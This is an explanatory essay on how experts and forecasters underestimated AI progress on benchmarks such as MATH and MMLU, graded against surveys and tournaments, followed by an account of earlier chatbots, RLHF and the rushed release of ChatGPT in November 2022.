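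MATH was much harder for AI. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the official one, and the best language model scored 6.9%. They also gave 20 problems to each of several university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

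Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger models did only slightly better. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3 has. They concluded that "we will likely need new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI would achieve on each benchmark by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, and the contest stayed open until the end of September. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

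| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. The other two results were within the forecasters' ranges, though progress on altered images was slower than they had expected.

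Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. The experienced forecaster Eli Lifland also missed by a wide margin, and thought his MATH forecast would probably have missed even with a better interface. Forecasters were also unlikely to fall far behind their rivals by missing. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reports bad misses on two questions and a finish of 70th out of 146.

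Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and had found their prediction of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have made even less accurate forecasts, and recalled someone calling MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Hardly any researchers had recorded a forecast, so this is only his impression.

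The improvement on MMLU came largely from using computing power more efficiently. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which set the record of 67.5%, took about as much computing power to train as the company's previous large model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. Gopher had already scored 60% in December 2021, exceeding the forecast for June within three months of the contest's close.

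### How Minerva reached 50%

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) described the model on the day the forecasts came due. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so the forecasters would have looked too optimistic if Google had waited another day.

The forecasters would not have deserved much credit for it, however, because Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested a model that OpenAI was already selling, and it scored 19.1%, well above the forecast. The forecasters had expected 21% for June 2023, and by then Minerva's 50.3% would have counted anyway. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

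Google built three sizes of Minerva from PaLM, a general language model it had announced in April 2022.

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, after training on technical text | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, with voting among many answers | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

Before each test problem, the researchers showed the model four other problems with worked solutions. This encouraged it to write out its reasoning, so that each step could build on the one before. Without further training, even the largest PaLM model solved fewer than one problem in eleven.

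Google then continued the training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The usual software for cleaning web pages often removes or garbles equations, so the researchers wrote their own to preserve them. This training raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. With it, even the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM with over sixty times as many parameters.

Finally, the researchers had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. This works because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If a model is right 35% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers, the right answer is still the most common. This method added another 17 percentage points but required much more computing for each problem. The scores counted only final answers, so some of the reasoning behind correct answers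 may have been faulty.

Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore largely right that scale alone would not be enough, since PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still failed at most of the problems. They had also expected the solution to need new algorithms, but Google managed with better data, a suitable prompt and repeated attempts. Scale still mattered, since the larger Minerva models did better at every stage.

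Forecasters could have found one clue in the MATH paper. A tiny version of GPT-2 trained on mathematics exercises scored 5.4%, almost as much as a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but did not have that training. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported a misleading result, that accuracy fell when their models wrote out solutions before answering. Google researchers published their main results on step-by-step prompting and voting in 2022, after the contest had closed, so the forecasters could not have known about them. They could still have allowed more for methods that no one had tried, because few people had worked on MATH yet and the low scores were weak evidence of what was possible.

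### Metaculus and the date of general AI

Over the same period, forecasters on Metaculus repeatedly changed their date for a weak form of general AI. To qualify, a single system had to do well on the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. According to Alexander, the forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about fifteen years. It fell sharply again in April and May 2022, and by mid-2022 the site's forecasts for general AI were in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

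PaLM came out in April 2022. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. One forecaster said PaLM showed that Google could turn money into better AI almost automatically, with "no performance ceiling in sight, and no slowdown". Another, who had thought the scaling laws plausible since GPT-3, said the new results were predictable but still removed uncertainty.

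This is a reasonable argument. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that scaling will keep working, which would bring general AI in 2030, and a 40% chance that it will stall, which would delay it until 2060. Their average date is 2042. If a new model shows that scaling still works, the date should move to 2030, even though they already thought this result more likely.

It does not explain why the date moved later after GPT-3. Alexander could find almost no reason for that, and thought the crowd had overreacted to GPT-3 in the first place. One of the site's top forecasters complained that the community had been far behind actual progress before the 2022 change and perhaps still was. Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested that big announcements often move the date because they make people rethink a question they have neglected for a year or two. If so, the timing of a change is weak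 evidence of how important the news was.

### The Metaculus AI tournament

Shorter-term questions are easier to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

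On average, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain. Prieto thought this could mean that AI was improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind.

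Prieto had doubts about that reading. The largest errors in the forecasts of computing power came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Another measure was the total power of the world's top supercomputers, many of which have little to do with AI. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The evidence is stronger that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, a finding in which Prieto was about 80% confident.

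The forecasts were also not very precise. Metaculus scored them by comparing the probability they gave to the true result with the probability it would get from an even spread over the whole range. Each extra point means the probability doubled. The AI forecasts averaged 0.7 points, or about 1.6 times the probability from an even spread, compared with 2.17 points for all such questions on the site. Part of the gap may be because many of the AI questions stopped taking forecasts more than a year before the answer was known.

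### Two writers who expected faster progress

Some people outside these surveys and contests had taken scaling more seriously. In May 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that existing kinds of neural networks would keep gaining abilities as they were made much larger, without a major new idea. Gwern admitted being surprised by how well GPT-3 worked, but thought most researchers had failed to draw the obvious conclusion from it.

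Gwern also argued in the essay that small reductions in loss might matter a great deal. A model first learns easy patterns in text, such as spelling and grammar, which produce most of the early improvement. To improve further, it has to predict harder things, such as which suspect the detective in a story will name. The last few percent of improvement may therefore require something like understanding. PaLM's results two years later supported Gwern's view that the gains from scale would continue, although its score of 8.8% on MATH shows that a larger model did not acquire every ability at once. The argument cannot be scored like a forecast because Gwern gave no dates or probabilities for particular products.

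In August 2021, about a year before joining OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a more specific forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how he thought AI might develop. Unlike the expert surveys, it covered products and their users as well as abilities.

| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and people pay for them | Largely right. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and began charging for a better version in February 2023 |
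| 2022 | The leading models learn from images and video as well as text | Mostly too early. The first ChatGPT handled only text |
| 2023 | Enormous excitement, much investment in start-ups, and many apps that do not work yet | Right |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain new users more slowly | Wrong. ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 300 million a year later |
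| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Too late. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| 2026 | Assistants finally do serious paid work, thanks to training on many games | The work came sooner, especially in programming, and mostly from other kinds of training |

His chatbot forecast for 2022 is impressive because it predicted a product and got the date right. But he expected the early chatbots to be mainly entertainment for a limited audience, whereas people used ChatGPT for homework, office writing and programming from the start. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which has not happened to nearly the extent he described.

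These two texts are famous partly because so much in them came true, while other confident predictions from the same years have been forgotten, so they are poor evidence that bold forecasters are usually right. But they do show that someone using public information in 2021 could expect chatbots to become a popular product the following year.

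## What experts forecast in the months before ChatGPT

In mid-2022, two organisations collected forecasts from hundreds of people. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters debated for about four months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, almost four months after the survey closed and one month after the tournament ended.

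### The 2022 survey of researchers

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts emailed about 4,270 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 of them (17%) replied. Nearly all the questions were the same as in the 2016 survey, and each respondent again saw a random selection. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts estimated that the survey would take about 15 minutes and asked for respondents' "current best guesses".

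Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059, two years earlier than the 2016 survey's date of 2061. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed between the surveys. Only 45 of the respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the two surveys mostly reflect the views of different people.

Alexander graded the shorter-term forecasts in June 2023. He counted nine milestones that AI had met earlier than the median respondent expected and none that were late, though none could have been late yet because the earliest median date was 2024.

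| Milestone | Year met | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group previously unknown objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Sort lists of numbers much longer than any it trained on | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
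| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

Alexander places eight of the nine results outside the experts' 90% confidence interval, meaning that the experts had given AI less than a 10% chance of meeting each milestone so soon. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, about three of the survey's 32 milestones would eventually have been met that early, but eight had been within a year.

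AI had already met three of the nine before the survey began. The organisers kept these questions so that the two surveys would match, and a few respondents answered "zero years". Alexander considered whether the others had been misled. Someone asked about a task that AI can already do might reasonably assume that the question is about something harder.

The five milestones dated 2022 in the table are a check on this idea. According to the judges who graded them, ChatGPT was the first system to meet them, so no system had done so by June. The researchers still expected them to take four to ten years. They gave similar answers whether AI had already done a task, would soon do it, or was nowhere near doing it.

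Alexander's count may be too low. In his table for the 2016 survey, he marked two other milestones as met by 2022: transcribing speech in many accents and building a three-dimensional model of a scene from a video. In his table for the 2022 survey, where each had a median date of 2027, he did not mark them as met. If he had, eleven milestones would have been early.

The respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do each task and how soon it did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, in 2024, but it had still not done so when Alexander wrote.

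The 2022 respondents had seen six more years of progress than the 2016 respondents, yet oddly they gave later dates for eight of the nine milestones in the table. Over the whole list, the median milestone moved three years later between the surveys. But the 2022 respondents were much more accurate about at least one hard task. They expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants by 2027, much closer to the actual date of about 2025 than the 2016 forecast of 2051. Forecasts also moved earlier for theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, from 2066 to 2037, and for a bestselling novel, from 2046 to 2032. The 2022 respondents' worst errors were about ordinary text tasks, many of which ChatGPT would soon perform.

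### How the tournament worked

The XPT gave its participants far more time to think. Its main subject was the chance that AI, nuclear war, disease or some other cause would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The organisers also wrote dozens of shorter-term questions, including several on AI, so they could check some of the answers within a few years.

About half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. The experts came from several fields, and only a minority specialised in AI. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, one of the organisers, said the team had spent about six months writing definitions. Everyone had to answer the questions on catastrophes, and each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions.

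*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined an online team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone could read the other teams' forecasts and arguments and revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this and together wrote over five million words of explanation.

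The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not do this for questions about 2100, since nobody will know the answers for decades. For some questions, they therefore also asked participants to predict what others in the tournament would forecast, and rewarded those who came close. Hadshar (2023) calls this "reciprocal scoring" in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* A participant who expects the others to weigh the evidence carefully can best predict their answer by doing the same. But someone can also win by knowing what the others believe, even if they are all wrong. Participants could also earn prizes for good written arguments.

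Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's views. Several participants described their experience in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to debate such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

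The experts who finished may also have been unusual. One commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another, quoting the tournament report, writes that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The XPT's experts are therefore not a good guide to what AI researchers in general would have said after the same amount of thought.

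### The AI forecasts, scored in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. Besides MATH and MMLU, the questions covered QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

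| Result | Probability from experts in the field | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' benchmark forecasts were passable, but both groups forecast the Olympiad result poorly. The experts' Brier score on that question was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

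The four results are not independent evidence, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved, and a person who was wrong about that would probably have been wrong about all four. The expert figures may also come from very few people. Only nine AI experts answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive, and if as few answered the benchmark questions, replacing two or three of them could have changed the results considerably.

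The superforecasters had less excuse than the 2021 contestants for underestimating progress on MATH. They could revise their forecasts until the end of October 2022, four months after Minerva's result, so they could have known that the 2021 forecasts for the same benchmark had been far too low.

At least one person, Jacob Steinhardt, learned from that miss. He had organised the 2021 contest, and in mid-2022 he published his own predictions for the following summer. According to Planned Obsolescence, the MATH result came in at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too optimistic about the first and slightly too cautious about the second. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he became "somewhat more optimistic" that experts could forecast accurately with a bit of training and the right incentives. But he was forecasting only one year ahead, which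 is easier than forecasting two or three.

### The cost of the largest training run

One of the tournament's questions was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Researchers considered computing very important to progress. In the 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked them how progress would have changed if the price of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 over a period when it actually fell by a factor of 20. The median answer was 60% less progress, compared with 25% less if there had been half as many researchers. Anyone who badly underestimated spending on computing was therefore likely to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

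Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $35 million and experts $60 million. For 2030, both groups expected about $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, thought this far too low. In 2023, she predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

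Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $78 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so if that estimate is right, a single run had already cost more than either group forecast for 2024 while they were still debating, though outsiders could not have known this. The same report put Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, at about $191 million, more than either group had expected for 2030. In mid-2024 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Companies rarely publish these costs, so it is hard to know exactly what the largest runs cost today or to check Cotra's date.

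Hadshar quotes many of the forecasters' reasons for their low estimates. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, although an earlier trend implied that the largest experiment would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion by 2021. Those figures made it reasonable to think that the fast growth had ended. One forecaster suggested that the recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off", and some expected technology companies to cut their budgets as borrowing became more expensive.

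Several teams also cited DeepMind's Chinchilla and concluded that companies would now build smaller models and run short of text to train them on. One team expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. But Chinchilla had taken about as much computing to train as the larger Gopher, so a smaller model did not necessarily need less computing.

Forecasters with higher estimates cited fierce competition between rich companies and the prospect that spending would grow as AI began to earn money. Some, following Cotra's earlier work, expected costs to keep rising rapidly until they neared the limit of what a technology company could afford.

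Extrapolation would have produced much higher figures. In May 2023 the research group Epoch published a model in which spending on the largest run would grow by 34% to 91% a year, starting from $60 million in 2023. At those rates, the largest run in 2030 would cost roughly $470 million to $5.6 billion. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply growth of 6% to 11% a year, and that the experts' answers imply 6% to 20%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Epoch used research that was not available when the tournament closed.

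Group discussion seems to have made the experts' estimates worse. According to a comment on Cotra's article by a reader who looked up this question in the full tournament report, the experts started much higher than the superforecasters but lowered their estimates after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Another commenter suspected that participants were deferring to one another. The experts may have had good reason to defer, since the superforecasters had better records on other subjects. About a third of the experts who answered this question worked in fields unrelated to AI, and they may have found it especially hard to defend a high estimate.

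### When would advanced AI arrive?

Participants also forecast when advanced AI would arrive. The organisers defined this as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060, and the median AI expert in 2046. On the day the tournament closed, the forecasts on Metaculus were 2028 for an easier version of general AI and 2040 for a harder one.

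The 2060 date is surprisingly late compared with the survey of AI researchers. They had given machines an even chance of beating people at *every* task by 2059, a far more demanding standard. AI was also the subject on which superforecasters and experts disagreed most. Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' answers on the date by 38%, but the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

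A follow-up survey, run between November 2022 and February 2023 without prizes for accuracy, raises doubts about how settled these opinions were. The superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although an event cannot be less likely over a longer period that includes the shorter one. About 26% of them gave at least an even chance of AI that could fully replace human workers by 2070, but about 38% agreed that general AI would arrive within 50 years. They had thought much harder about AI than the survey respondents of 2016 and 2022, but the wording of a question could still change their answers.

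Some of the tournament's AI forecasts extend to 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about advanced AI for decades, would say by then that general AI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, but there were only five of them.

### Who was more accurate overall

The superforecasters made larger errors on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that across the resolved questions they were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

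The experts may have done better on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Moving every technology forecast earlier because of the AI results would have made the forecasts on both climate questions worse.

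The typical participant also failed to beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen, such as disasters, or about quantities that change slowly. When no disaster happens, a forecaster who gave each one a small chance scores slightly worse than a rule that always predicts none. This result is weak evidence of how the rules would do on AI questions alone. On MATH, the no-change forecast would have been Minerva's 50%, far below the 94.8% that AI had reached by the start of 2025.

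Experts and skilled forecasters still scored better than educated members of the public, whose forecasts the institute also collected. The public's scores were 1.82 standard deviations below those of the median participant. In a normal distribution, someone that far below average would be at about the third percentile.

Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answer. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. It cannot correct an error that most of the group shares, and even the median forecasts of training costs were far too low.

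The organisers had hoped that the short-run questions would show whose views on the distant future deserved more trust. But so far, the institute has found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the risk they assigned to any of the catastrophes by 2100.

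## How ChatGPT came to be released, and why its makers expected little

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had been testing capable chatbots of its own for almost three years, and at least three other companies had built one. Few members of the public had used any of them.

### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google announced the chatbot Meena in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Human judges decided whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had said. "That's nice" makes sense after almost anything, so it doesn't count as specific. Meena averaged 79% over the two measures, compared with 86% for people talking to each other. Mitsuku, which had won the Loebner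 Prize four years running, scored 56%, according to MIT Technology Review.

Judges gave higher scores to the versions of Meena that were better at predicting the next token. The relationship was nearly linear across the eight versions Google compared, and Adiwardana and colleagues thought a human-level score might be within reach if prediction kept improving. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws the same month, so a reader of both papers had some reason to expect that larger models would soon converse about as well as people. It was not a strong reason, because eight versions of one system are a small sample and casual conversation is a poor test of whether a chatbot is useful.

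Google did not let the public try Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) cited safety and bias problems in a post on the company's blog, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, and wrote that "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They said Google might make the model available in the coming months to help other researchers.

In May 2021, Google announced a second chatbot, LaMDA, whose largest version had 137 billion parameters. For more than a year, hardly anyone outside the company could talk to it. In June 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him.

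That August Google began admitting small groups of Americans with Android phones to only three guided demos, as Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported. One demo described imaginary places, one broke a goal into smaller tasks, and one talked about dogs. Users could get steps for starting a garden, but had no open chat box for other requests. *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022) quotes the company's warning that the demos "aren't finished products". When Google (2022) opened registration in New Zealand in October, it wrote of "a great responsibility to get this right".

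Meta took more risks. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a website open to anyone in the United States. According to The Verge's *Google has opened up the waitlist*, people soon got it to say creepy or untruthful things. Some also got it to criticise Meta's chief executive. Meta left it online, but it never became popular. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe.

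On 15 November Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on research papers. Users quickly showed that it could produce convincing but false research, and Meta took the demo down after three days. The team said it had paused the demo in response to feedback, and left the model available to researchers.

The public had freer access to Character.AI, a start-up founded by Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had both worked on Google's chatbots. From September 2022 anyone could use its website to talk to invented characters or imitations of famous people. The site carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. Kokotajlo had predicted something close to this for 2022, a chatbot that was fun but erratic. Character.AI attracted far less attention than ChatGPT would ten weeks later.

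Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI employees, said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It did not want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating what was possible. It began to offer Claude to customers only when the public had access to something nearly as good.

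### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model that has only learned to predict web text does not reliably do what a user asks. Given the line "Write a polite letter to my landlord about the leak", it may write the letter, or it may instead continue with another request, such as "Write an angry letter to my neighbour about the noise", because on a web page the first line could easily belong to a list of exercises.

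OpenAI dealt with this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers had first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers.

First, the contractors wrote good answers to requests, some from OpenAI's customers and some they had made up. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these requests with their answers, so that it learned to respond to a request with an answer.

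Next, the contractors ranked several answers that the model had produced to the same request. Ranking answers is easier than writing them, and OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 requests. It used them to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a contractor prefers A is taken to be:

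P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the contractor prefers A. If A is one point ahead, the chance is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The language model answers another 31,000 requests, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers. But the reward model only approximates human taste, so it may give high scores to strange answers that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from each score, and the penalty grew as the language model moved further from the version trained on examples.

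The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to improve its answers. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had not helped to produce the training data had similar preferences. However, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias, and it still invented facts and sometimes treated a false premise in a question as true.

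The small InstructGPT presumably contained much less knowledge than GPT-3, so the comparison shows that a model can become much more useful without gaining knowledge. The improvement hardly showed in benchmark scores, so anyone who followed AI only through those scores would have missed a change that users strongly preferred. RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, although the researchers could prevent most of the drop by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training. The contractors also clearly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on large collections of public benchmark tasks.

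### What developers could already buy

OpenAI began selling access to InstructGPT in January 2022. It also sold newer models from the GPT-3.5 family, which it fine-tuned in a similar way. The models were mainly for developers, but since November 2021 anyone in a supported country had been able to open an account without joining a waiting list and type requests into a test page called the Playground. By the autumn of 2022, the largest models cost about two cents per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

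ChatGPT was another fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that its abilities on standard benchmarks were not very different from those of the earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what users want, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

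The main change was that OpenAI had trained the model on conversations. Contractors favoured replies that asked a follow-up question when a request was unclear, and replies that did not pretend to be human. Users could correct a misunderstanding or ask for changes instead of having to fit everything into one careful prompt. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact". ChatGPT was also free. In its launch post, OpenAI called it a sibling of InstructGPT and said it wanted feedback on its strengths and weaknesses.

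Sales to developers had given OpenAI little reason to expect a mass market. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that the only real businesses people had built on GPT-3 were in copywriting. But he had noticed that developers were chatting with the models in the Playground just because they found it interesting. Ouyang and colleagues classified 8.4% of a sample of customers' requests as chat. These were early signs of demand, though from people much more interested in AI than most.

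### Two weeks in November

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, the team liked WebGPT's conversational style and connected a similar interface to GPT-3.5. They considered making the product a specialized tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general.

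Meanwhile, OpenAI had a much better model, GPT-4, by August 2022 and planned to release a chatbot based on it early in 2023. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a Forbes report that the company shelved the general chatbot that autumn to work on specialised ones. OpenAI returned to the general chatbot in November, after the specialised ones had failed to catch on among its own staff.

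*ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which reports that in mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using the older model. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4. ChatGPT came out 13 days later.

Three people with knowledge of the company told Roose that OpenAI hurried because some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and because they hoped to collect feedback for GPT-4. The Atlantic later reported rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If those rumours influenced the decision, holding Claude back did not prevent the race Anthropic was worried about.

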